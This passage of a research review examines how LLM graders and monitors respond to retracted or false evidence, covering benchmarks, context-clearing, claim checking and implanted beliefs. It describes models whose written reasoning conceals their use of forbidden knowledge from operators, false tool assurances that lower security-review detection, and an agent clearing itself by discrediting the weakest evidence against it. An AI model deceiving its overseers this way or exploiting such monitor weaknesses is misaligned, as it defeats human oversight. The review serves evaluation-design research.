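The results for FOLIO and ProofWriter are harder to interpret because the right answer in every should-change case was "unknown". A model that answers "unknown" after any withdrawal would get all of these cases right and all of the should-stay cases wrong. On FOLIO, Gemma-3-4B scored 89.8% on should-change cases and 7.2% on should-stay cases, about what it would get by answering "unknown" nine times in ten without considering the premises. In the published FOLIO should-stay examples, the withdrawn premise had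 nothing to do with the conclusion, so even an irrelevant retraction may be enough to make a model answer "unknown".

Models also treated a lack of support as proof of the opposite. In one ProofWriter problem, the withdrawals removed every reason to think a bald eagle was blue. Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that the statement could not be derived, but then answered "false" instead of "unknown". The problem called for dropping the claim (contraction), but the model accepted its opposite (revision). A grader could make the same error by treating the withdrawal of a failing test result as evidence that the program works.

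When the models answered directly, only bAbI showed the opposite pattern. On bAbI, they did worse when they had to go back to an earlier location than when the withdrawn report made no difference.

### Reasons, instructions and training

Writing a brief reason raised models' accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same, by 13 to 28 percentage points across all four tasks. But it also made some models more likely to keep an answer that should change. On SimplePriority, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 97.5% when the answer should stay the same and fell from 55.8% to 43.2% when it should change. Mistral-7B stayed below 10% on cases where the answer should stay the same, with or without a reason.

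Instructions to reassess helped much less. Park and colleagues tried several on five of the models, such as telling them to exclude the withdrawn evidence and keep the previous answer if it still had support. Instructions of this type raised direct should-stay accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across the four tasks, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to be careful and accurate. On SimplePriority, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement there did not depend on telling the model what to reconsider. Some of the gain may not have come from the instructions, because the researchers generated the first answers separately for the condition without instructions.

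To find out what the second answer depended on, the researchers blocked nine models' attention to the original evidence, to the models' own first answers, or to both. They applied the block at the last token before the second answer. In the should-stay cases of SimplePriority, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9 points.

Blocking the first answer raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.2% to 51.4% and lowered Gemma-3-4B's from 61.7% to 43.8%. Because these large effects are in opposite directions, the small average effect doesn't show that the first answer hardly matters. The unblocked comparison also used different software and separately generated first answers. A later version used matched conversations and blocked attention from a few tokens at different points. In that version, hiding the evidence lowered scores by only 4.0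 points on average.

Even in a perfectly matched test, information from the evidence could still reach the answer through later tokens, so the evidence may have mattered even if blocking it has little effect. A large effect would not show that the model reconsidered the evidence.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The researchers trained five models on the correct answers after a withdrawal, using 250 base cases from one task at a time. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for models tested on the task they trained on and for models trained only on SimplePriority.

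| Test | Same task: stay | Same task: change | SimplePriority training: stay | SimplePriority training: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | +44.5 | +9.2 | – | – |
| bAbI | +31.5 | +44.7 | +5.8 | +5.1 |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +2.3 | +6.0 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +33.7 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Qwen3-14B, for example, rose from 17.1% to 99.8% on the should-stay cases of SimplePriority and stayed at 100% on the others. But it may have learned only to choose the top scorer, rather than to reconsider evidence. Every training example in that task ended with a withdrawn priority, so a model could get full marks by always choosing the top scorer, whatever the retraction said. That shortcut wouldn't help on the other tasks, which fits the small gains there. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 16.4% to 5.6% on the should-stay cases of FOLIO after training on SimplePriority. The FOLIO figures are less certain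 than 500 base cases would suggest, because the researchers made those cases from only 24 original problems by renaming things, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

Training models on the four tasks one after another improved performance on all four, though models sometimes lost part of what they had learned earlier unless training continued to include it. A developer who knows what kinds of retraction an evaluator will encounter could train for them, but should not expect that training to cover other kinds.

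### Models that refuse to revise

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) report the opposite failure on *DERELAB*, a benchmark that tests whether models give up a conclusion when new evidence defeats it. Its default-reasoning problems use invented objects and rules that generally hold but allow exceptions. For example, a model might conclude that an object is heavy because it is red, red objects are generally cubic, and cubic objects are generally heavy. Later messages add facts one at a time, and after each one the model judges whether the conclusion holds and whether the new fact strengthened or weakened it.

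Sadhu and colleagues compared how a model responded to supporting and defeating facts when it already believed the conclusion. GPT-5.1 gave the right verdict about 97% of the time when the new fact supported its belief and 3.5% of the time when the new fact defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right verdict after only 20.3% of them. This resembles the behaviour of the models that acknowledged a clarification without acting on it.

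Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a model that answered "yes" whatever it read would show an even larger gap. The scoring may also be too strict. The expected verdict is "no" when a new fact breaks a link in the chain, but an object that is not cubic could be heavy for some other reason, so "unknown" is arguably the better answer, as it was for the library. The researchers report that several models kept answering "yes", but GPT-5-mini kept its first answer in only about 2% of the conversations where the right answer changed. Some of its errors may have been reasonable answers of "unknown". GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43%, which is stronger evidence of a real failure to revise.

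The same model can show both failures. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on SimplePriority, but on FOLIO it gave the right answer in only 40.8% of the should-stay cases. On DERELAB's default reasoning, with extended thinking switched off, it was 67 points less accurate on defeating facts than on supporting ones.

Part of the difference may arise because the correction bears more directly on the answer in SimplePriority than in DERELAB. In SimplePriority, the retraction names the candidate the model has just chosen, and a weak model may read it as a rejection of that candidate. In DERELAB, the new fact may concern a link several steps away, and the model has to work out that it matters. In another part of the benchmark, most models became less confident of the right answer as the number of steps grew. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

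A model's behaviour also depends on whether someone challenges it. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 overreacted to opposing advice, but when the adviser agreed or offered no opinion, it never changed an answer it could see. In Dutta and Moharir's tests, the judges that changed their verdicts in response to arguments had reported high confidence in them.

### A grader with two reasons to fail an answer

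Suppose a model grades a student's program out of 10, with a pass mark of 7. It takes off 3 points for a test failure listed in a report and 4 because the program stores passwords without encrypting them, so the program fails with a 3. The course operator then withdraws the report, explaining that the testing machine had run another student's file.

The grader should restore the 3 points and leave the other deduction alone, which raises the grade to 6, still a fail. If the grade stays at 3, the withdrawn report still has its full influence. If the grader apologises and awards a 10, it has treated the retraction as a defence of the whole program. The residual share, measured as before, would then be (10 − 6) / (3 − 6), or −133%.

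Now suppose the remaining fault is a lack of comments, for which the grader deducts only 2 points. The same retraction then raises the grade from 5 to 8, and the verdict should change to a pass. Since the retraction is identical in both cases, the grader can get both verdicts right only by considering the remaining fault.

A monitor that retracts too much after a correction is also a security problem. For example, a monitor might flag an agent's session because the agent deleted a log and copied a password file. If an engineer then shows that the log deletion was routine, the copied password file still needs an explanation. Dropping the whole alarm would let an agent clear itself by discrediting the weakest evidence against it.

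One safeguard, borrowed from truth maintenance, is for the grader to list each deduction with the evidence for it, so that withdrawing a piece of evidence removes only the deductions that depend on it. This is safer than relying on the grader to find the other fault again. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven faults, one at a time, in a submission that had scored well. Only one, the use of simulated data, substantially affected the scores.

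*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a correction of this limited kind in a real AI-graded programming course. In ten appeals, students disputed particular deductions or the system's judgment that an answer was incorrect. The course raised code quality scores by 7 points for everyone affected, including students who had not appealed.

### Why a test needs verdicts that should stay

A developer might test whether a grader accepts corrections by collecting cases in which a false report caused a fail, withdrawing the report, and counting how many verdicts change to a pass. If every verdict should change, a grader that accepts any correction will score 100%. Park and colleagues' results on SimplePriority show how badly such a test could rank models.

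| Model | Should change | Should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100.0% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8% | 91.1% |

If the test had only should-change cases, the two Qwen models would tie for first place and OLMo-3-7B would beat Llama-3.1-8B. The should-stay cases put Llama-3.1-8B ahead of OLMo-3-7B and separate the two Qwen models by 80 points. A test with only should-stay cases would be just as misleading, because a grader that ignored every correction would get full marks.

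Earlier benchmarks did not test cases where a conclusion still holds after one of the reasons for it is removed. According to Park and colleagues, ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) includes items whose answers should stay the same, but creates them by adding an irrelevant fact. When it removes support, the correct answer always becomes "uncertain". The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every question after an edit, so it got all the support-removal items right.

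Dhanda's scoring separately counts how often a model keeps an outdated answer, changes an answer that should stay, or falls back on "uncertain". Qwen3-1.7B kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where it had started out right and should have changed, and it never changed an answer unnecessarily. Phi-4-mini kept its old answer in 20% of such cases, and its rate of unnecessary changes was 10%. Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 items, so these rates are rough.

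For a grader, the should-stay items should include retractions of irrelevant information and retractions of a real reason for the verdict when another reason is sufficient. A grader might handle the first kind by detecting that the information doesn't affect the verdict, but still wrongly change its verdict when a reason it used is retracted. Retractions should be worded the same way in should-stay and should-change items, or the grader could learn to respond to the wording.

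### Larger and newer models

Park and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and larger size helped on the simplest task but not reliably on the others. Gemma-3-27B kept the right candidate in 89.3% of the SimplePriority cases, compared with 61.7% for the 4B version, but in only about 26% of the should-stay cases in each of FOLIO and ProofWriter. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than Gemma-3-27B on SimplePriority and worse on the other two.

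DERELAB tests newer models, including GPT-5.1 and the Gemma 4 family, but mainly for reluctance to revise. It also measures one form of overcorrection, which is changing an answer after an irrelevant update. In problems about branching categories, Llama-3.1-8B did this more than a third of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did it less than 1% of the time.

Extended thinking seems to matter more than size. It cut Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and defeating facts from 67 points to less than one. Guo and colleagues gave reasoning models booking and scheduling tasks, and these models made almost no clear errors when later messages withdrew requirements. SimplePriority would therefore probably be easy for today's strongest models.

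Grading is a harder test because the remaining evidence may require judgement rather than a comparison of numbers. The data science study used recent graders, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but it tested whether they noticed planted faults, not how they responded to a retraction. None of these studies gave a late-2026 model two reasons for a verdict and then withdrew one.

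## Removing the material and judging again

If a developer cannot rely on an evaluator to respond correctly to a retraction, they can remove the false material from the context and ask for a new verdict. The table lists four approaches. The first removes the most, and the last removes nothing but controls the order in which the evaluator reads the material.

| Method | What the evaluator reads before its final verdict | Extra cost |
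|---|---|---|
| Fresh judgement | The item and the grading criteria, in a new call | One call |
| Omitting earlier replies | The conversation without anything the model wrote | None, and the context gets shorter |
| Separate checking | The full record, with the result of a check on each claim | One call for the check |
| Verdict first | The item alone, then everything else | One more reply |

### Fresh judgement

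Making a fresh judgement in a new call reproduces the clean arm of the three-arm test. The remaining practical questions are how much better this works than asking again in the same conversation and what useful information the new call loses.

Song (2026) tested the first in *Cross-Context Review*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, including Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then looked for the errors under four conditions.

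| Review | What the reviewer saw | Errors found | Complaints that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| New conversation, with request | The work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, first review | Everything so far | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | Everything so far, including the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

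The last row most closely matches a corrected evaluator, because the model judges again while it can still see its first verdict. A review in a new conversation did significantly better than this condition (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the original conversation (p = 0.26).

The advantage also varied widely between runs. The new conversation's F1 score was 18.5 points higher than the second review's in the first run, 2.5 points higher in the second and 0.2 points lower in the third. An earlier version of the paper reported that the new conversation beat all three alternatives. Song later dropped one run of the single review because Song could not confirm that its records were the model's unedited output. Without that run, the advantage over a single review was no longer significant.

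Planting the errors may have hidden part of the benefit of a new conversation. A model that makes its own mistake has often written down its reasons, whereas the original conversation presumably contained no reasoning in favour of the planted errors. Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches that the models themselves had written, and found a clearer advantage for a new conversation.

### What a failed attempt costs the next one

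*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) presents a simple model of why a fresh start might help. A task has T steps, and one mistake makes the whole attempt fail. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. Yang assumes that ε is higher when a failed attempt is still in the context.

An evaluator that must correctly check an answer against all ten of its requirements fits this description. With a 5% error rate per requirement, it succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the failed attempt raises the error rate to 10%, its success rate falls to about 35% (0.90¹⁰).

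Writing p₀ for the chance of success in a clean context and p₁ for the chance in a contaminated one, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹.

If the developer clears the context before every retry, p₀ replaces p₁. The table applies this to the ten-step example.

| Attempts allowed | Failed attempts kept | Context cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
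| 2 | 74% | 84% |
| 3 | 83% | 94% |

Two clean attempts are worth slightly more than three contaminated ones. Yang proves that clearing the context always helps, but this follows directly from the assumption that a failed attempt raises the error rate. In practice, a failed attempt may also help, for instance if it contains an error message explaining what went wrong.

The evidence that contamination has this effect is thin. Yang fitted the contamination model to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first try and 81.2% within three. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The model matches the actual 81.2%, but only because Yang chose its one free parameter to do so. The shortfall could also arise because some tasks are too hard for the agent however often it tries. Yang's other data suggest that this matters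 a lot. A second agent, which started afresh on each try and so carried over no contamination, solved 33.2% of tasks on the first try and 49.5% within five, compared with the 86.7% expected from independent tries.

The model also depends on someone noticing the failure. A coding agent can run tests, but a judge usually gets no signal that its verdict was wrong.

### Leaving out the model's own replies

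A less drastic method keeps every user message and replaces each of the model's replies with a placeholder. This removes a provisional verdict and the reasoning behind it. It does not remove a false statement in a user's message, so it suits an evaluator whose main problem is its own earlier work.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations with and without the models' earlier replies, and had GPT-5 compare the results. Without the replies, the models stayed on topic about as well, and the quality of their answers fell modestly. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping the full text and used about an eighth of the context. Deleting the whole history made answers much worse. Removing the replies may do so little harm partly because 36.4% of the users'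 later messages made sense on their own.

The researchers also looked for mistakes that GPT-5.2 had carried over from its earlier replies, such as a setting for one data-analysis method that reappeared in code for another. An annotator model found carried-over material in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%). The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated 96 of the flagged replies. The annotator found no carried-over material in the new versions.

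This suggests that the content of the earlier replies, not the length of the context, causes the problem. But the figure of zero is partly true by definition, because a model cannot carry over a mistake from a reply that is no longer there. Some of the mistakes might also have disappeared on a second try with the original history.

Whether omission helps depends on where the necessary information is. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) compares tasks at both extremes.

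| Task | Full context | Replies omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Code, hard items | 15.8% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics, hard items | 60.0% | 85.0% |
| Database queries, hard items | 4.0% | 32.0% |
| Database queries, all items | 56.1% | 69.2% |
| Customer service with tools | 68.4% to 78.9% | 0% |

In the first four rows, a user reveals a problem piece by piece, so the user's messages together contain everything the model needs. The hard items are those the model had mostly failed with the full context, so the gain on them is exaggerated, and the 13-point rise on all database items is a better guide.

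In the last row, three models tried to fix customers' phone problems by running diagnostic tools. Omission deleted the only part of the conversation that contained the tools' results, so the models repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps, and none completed a single task. A judge that grades an essay is like the first group, since the user supplies the essay and the criteria. A monitor that has spent several turns searching a log is like the last group, and omission would delete its evidence along with its provisional verdict.

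### Who prepares the clean version

The same study tried a more selective method to keep what is useful. A second model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and writes a statement of what the user wants. It then compares the assistant's replies with that statement. If it finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the statement and a list of the work it judged correct. This takes two or three extra calls each time. On all database items, the method raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%, more than omission did. With tools, it scored 57.9% to 71.9%, which avoided the collapse but did not improve on the full context.

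Having a model summarise the conversation faithfully did not help on the database items, where scores were between 47.7% and 53.3%. The model did not flag any of the assistant's mistakes in 340 summaries, so it presumably passed them on. The one-sentence summaries that Huang and colleagues used may have worked better because they left out most of the detail.

The analyser also needed to work without seeing the contaminated text. In one version of the method, letting it see the assistant's replies while it wrote its statement cut accuracy from 80% to 40% in mathematics and from 53% to 11% in code. The models did better with no analyser at all, reaching 60% and 16%. Each comparison used only about 20 items, but the drops are large. In a separate, even smaller test, telling the analyser to treat the assistant's interpretations only as hypotheses worked much less well than hiding the replies.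 A developer who wants a fresh judgement should therefore not ask the exposed evaluator to write the summary that the new evaluator will read.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

Separate checking keeps the record but tests its claims before the evaluator gives a verdict. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this in models that review code for security faults. Many such models receive notes from an analysis tool along with the code. These notes can be false assurances that the code contains a safety check, or false alarms that a check is missing.

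The study used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions. Each pair contained a function with a known fault and the same function after programmers had repaired it. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 reviews. Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same operations in the same function to isolate the effect of falsehood.

Showing models all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to +7. The harm from false assurances was much larger than this gain. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the faulty functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Liu and Gao later added seven models, and false assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 points.

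False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. With false alarms, deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions, up from 67% with true notes. It seems to have looked for the check that was missing according to the note and found it.

Accuracy can mislead here because a false alarm can't change many verdicts from a model that already calls nearly every function faulty. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards what it claimed. In the seven added models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average difference was 16 points after rounding, with a 95% interval from 10 to 24. Liu and Gao had predicted this difference in writing before they ran the seven models.

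The models could usually have caught the false assurances. In its reviews, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm prompts a model to look for something, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking.

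Telling the model to look did not reliably improve detection. Liu and Gao tried four instructions on a set of functions, and the best one, which presented each assurance as a claim to verify, raised detection from 64% to 82%. On 192 new pairs, it raised detection only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Picking the best of several instructions tends to exaggerate its effect when the same functions are used to pick it and to measure it. The effects of warnings given to model judges may also be exaggerated when the evidence is one small test.

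What worked better was to split the task in two:

1. One call reads the code and the notes, and marks each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unclear.
2. A second call reviews the code. It sees the notes that survived, and a separate list of the claims that the code contradicts.

This doubles the number of calls, though the first call produces little text. Liu and Gao set the procedure and their predictions in advance, then tested the procedure once on 300 new pairs. The table shows the share of faulty functions that each model detected.

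| Model | True notes | False assurances | False assurances, with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | about 60% | 54% | 66% |
| qwen-plus | 89% | 78% | 84% |

The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the 6-point gain for qwen-plus was not (p = 0.13). Compared with a baseline where the models saw only true notes, about 45% of the damage from false notes remained for qwen-plus, while deepseek-chat ended up about 6 points better.

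This may be because refuting the claim that a check exists amounts to saying that the check is missing, which is the fault the reviewer is looking for. The first call therefore withdrew a false claim and also supplied evidence for the opposite. That would also explain why, in earlier tests, deleting the refuted claims gained only 6 points while showing them gained 13. People likewise give up a false explanation more easily when they get another in its place. A judge told that its copy of an earlier score was wrong gets no such clue about the right grade, so separate checking might help it less.

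### Recording a verdict first

The last method keeps the material that might mislead the evaluator, but the evaluator reads it only after judging the item on its own and recording a verdict. Forensic scientists have developed a version for people, called linear sequential unmasking.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements when the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

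*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes sequential unmasking, in which an examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its distinctive features without seeing the suspect's fingerprints. The examiner then sees the suspect's prints and must document any change to the first analysis. The procedure also limits which changes the examiner may make.

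The suspect's prints are relevant, since the examiner needs them to make a comparison. But an examiner who sees them first may start to find their features in a blurred mark. According to *Biased and Biasing*, this kind of circular reasoning contributed to the FBI wrongly matching a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, at least partly in response to that finding.

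A newer version of the procedure applies to other kinds of evidence. Experts should begin with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the disputed document before seeing a sample of the suspect's writing. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for planning this order in real cases.

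Some crime laboratories go further and withhold information that an examiner does not need. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes an analysis by Bill Thompson, according to which irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes an examiner readier to declare a match. His analysis counters the usual objection to withholding information, also reported there, that background information makes decisions more accurate.

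Recording a verdict first does not stop people from changing it. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* studied deaths from a single gunshot wound and found that participants revised the conclusions they had drawn from the autopsy to fit the other information they received, whatever order it came in. That may have been sensible, because a single wound is often weak evidence of whether a death was murder or suicide.

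Language models show a similarly weak effect. Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat review each function without notes, then reconsider after seeing them. In their development tests, this raised detection under false assurances by only 5 points, compared with 13 for separate checking. It also raised accuracy with true notes by 5 points. A recorded verdict may also make a model revise its answer too rarely, since Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was visible.

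Recording the first verdict is useful even if the model later changes it. If the later material turns out to be false, the operator already has a verdict from before the evaluator read it. Comparing the two verdicts also shows how much the material affected the judgment in that case. However, the operator has to plan ahead and record the first verdict before the evaluator reads the material.

### A judge needs its source material

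A fresh judgement excludes misleading material only if someone knows what to leave out. If nobody has noticed that an earlier score is false, the developer will copy it into the new call with everything else. Checking claims separately can uncover false ones that nobody has noticed, but only if the evaluator has something to check them against. For example, a model can check a claim about line 12 of the code by reading that line, but it can't determine from the code whether a manager approved the change.

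A cautious developer might therefore withhold everything doubtful, but this can keep the judge from noticing errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give an answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

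The researchers then had three judges assess 1,100 claims with and without the source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even the most expensive judge, which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, did far worse without the document than the cheapest did with it.

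Feedback from an uninformed judge can be worse than no feedback. In another test, models revised their answers after reading a judge's complaints, and a program checked whether the answers met requirements such as length and format. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that had seen only the answers, the revised answers met 70%, compared with 87% when the models revised without feedback.

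That judge had unusually little information because it was not shown the user's request. In a follow-up on 300 answers, the judge was shown the request but not the specific requirements, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. A developer could create the same situation by removing a contaminated system prompt that also contained the grading rules.

Developers can often cut much of the source if they keep the right part. Kumar and colleagues gave one judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, or 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the whole source, but made slightly more false complaints. When the researchers supplied a source belonging to a different answer, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. Even accurate extra material can do harm. On news summaries, adding a good reference summary to the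 article lowered the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, apparently because the judge objected to true statements that the reference had left out.

### When one document is both false and necessary

Suppose a monitor has to decide whether an agent was allowed to delete a database. Its only evidence is an incident report that lists the agent's commands correctly but wrongly states that a manager approved them. If the developer removes the report to get rid of the false approval, the monitor also loses its evidence of what the agent did.

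Removing every statement of the suspect kind is a poor solution. Liu and Gao deleted all the assurances from the analysis notes and left the rest. This did not help models that would otherwise have read false assurances, and when the notes were true it lowered detection by 10 points. Automatic rewriting also discards too much. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, the analyser's method removed a planted false statement in 123 of 126 conversations but kept only 5 of 66 ordinary passages from the assistant's earlier replies.

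The best solution is to find the same facts somewhere else. If the database keeps its own log of commands, the developer can give that log to a new call and leave the report out. Otherwise someone has to ask the manager, and then either cut the sentence about the approval or mark it as false. Cutting it works only if the rest of the report doesn't depend on it. If the author called the deletion routine because of the approval, whoever edits the report has to notice the connection and cut that description too.

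## Influence that deletion from the context does not reach

A new call leaves out the old conversation, but false information may still reach the evaluator. The model may have learned it in training, the system may have saved it in a memory that later calls can read, or another document in the new context may repeat it.

### Telling a model to ignore what it learned

Suppose a model has to grade the reasoning in an essay from early 2023 that predicted an election. The result was probably in the model's training data, and the grade should not depend on it. The developer can't remove the result by editing the prompt, so the obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore it.

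Researchers who test how well models forecast have the same problem. They want to use past events because the outcomes are known, but the model may know them too. Some therefore tell the model to use only information from before a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this simulated ignorance with real ignorance. They gave nine models yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. 201 of the questions were resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and 276 were resolved after the latest. For both sets, they told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023.

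Each forecast received a Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on outcomes they could have learned and 0.24 on outcomes they could not. With the instruction, 52% of that gap remained.

Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, scoring 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. Li and colleagues also found a set of questions from late 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's training data ends but after GPT-5.1's does. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model could have known the answers to.

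The table shows the gap that remained after the instruction, for models that answered directly and for models that first wrote out their reasoning.

| Type of model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary models | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Three models trained for reasoning | 0.086 | 0.097 |

Writing out the reasoning did not help, and it rarely revealed the problem. Only 1.2% of the reasoning models' explanations and 1.8% of the other models' mentioned anything from after the cutoff date, so an operator who checked the explanations would have concluded that nearly all the models were obeying.

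Li and colleagues suggest that training for both correct answers and compliant reasoning teaches models to justify an outcome they already know. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison includes only three reasoning models. Those models may also have known more of the outcomes to begin with, so a larger remaining gap does not show that they ignored a smaller share of what they knew.

The subject of the question made a larger difference. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues think knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress because those events appear so often in the models' training data. If so, an evaluator would have the most trouble ignoring the best-known facts about a case.

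### Personas that have never heard of a product

Companies use language models to simulate survey respondents, including people who know nothing about a product. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested whether the model's own knowledge affects these respondents' ratings. They paired obscure real items with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, and "Psyllyer humb". The same persona rated both on a seven-point scale. No information exists about the invented items, so their ratings serve as the control.

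In one condition, the researchers told the models in the prompt that the persona had never heard of the item. When asked whether the persona knew the real items, two of the models each answered no in all 96 trials. But in the rating experiment, which used five GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented twins (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference appeared in every model and in 72 of the 88 pairs.

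For real items with a bad record, the average difference was only 0.08 points, and its interval included zero. This average combined two opposite effects. Real items scored 0.36 points below their twins when the question was about safety, as it was for household chemicals and food additives, but 0.44 points above them for companies and civic organisations. This may be because the model marked down chemicals it had learned were dangerous, but rated a company with a poor record above one that did not seem to exist. Lee and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

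The names may explain part of these differences. Even with no persona, the models rated the invented twins of well-regarded items higher than the twins of badly regarded ones, probably because some names sounded better than others. The remaining effect was also modest. In a condition without the "never heard of it" sentence, low-knowledge personas gave the favourable items an average of 3.89, while expert personas gave them 5.51. Still, a persona's denial that it knows an item is poor evidence that the model's knowledge has not affected its rating.

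### Beliefs from a prompt and beliefs from training

The outcomes and products in these experiments were real, but training can also leave a model with false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately created some to test how firmly a model would hold them. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F.

The researchers tried three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B each false belief. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the most effective one. For training, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The third method, editing the model's internal connections directly, rarely produced a belief that the model applied consistently.

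Both the prompted and the trained beliefs affected related tasks. For example, a model that believed the claim about cakes would use the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The researchers then challenged the beliefs. In one test, they told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the false claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions.

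The models often dropped the prompted beliefs but mostly kept the trained ones. The main exceptions were trained claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens also barely changed the answers of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model that the researchers had trained on false claims.

The warning about fine-tuning did not identify the false claim, so the model had to work out which of its beliefs to doubt. Greenspan and Loftus's participants had the same difficulty when a debriefing did not identify the false details. But most trained beliefs also persisted when the opponent in the debate identified the false claim.

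False information in a prompt is not always easy to correct. The model had learned the right baking temperature in training and could return to it once someone challenged the prompt. But a judge that reads a false score for a particular student's essay has no earlier knowledge of the right score, so it can recover only by grading the essay again.

An operator may also be unable to detect a trained belief from the model's internal activity. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on that activity to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event set after the model's training data ended.

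### Training a claim out again

Developers can try to remove a claim from a model through further training, which is called unlearning. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tried this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* with claims from scientific papers, including 91 retracted papers. They wrote several types of question about each claim and divided them into two sets. If unlearning removes the claim itself, training on one set should also make the model fail the other.

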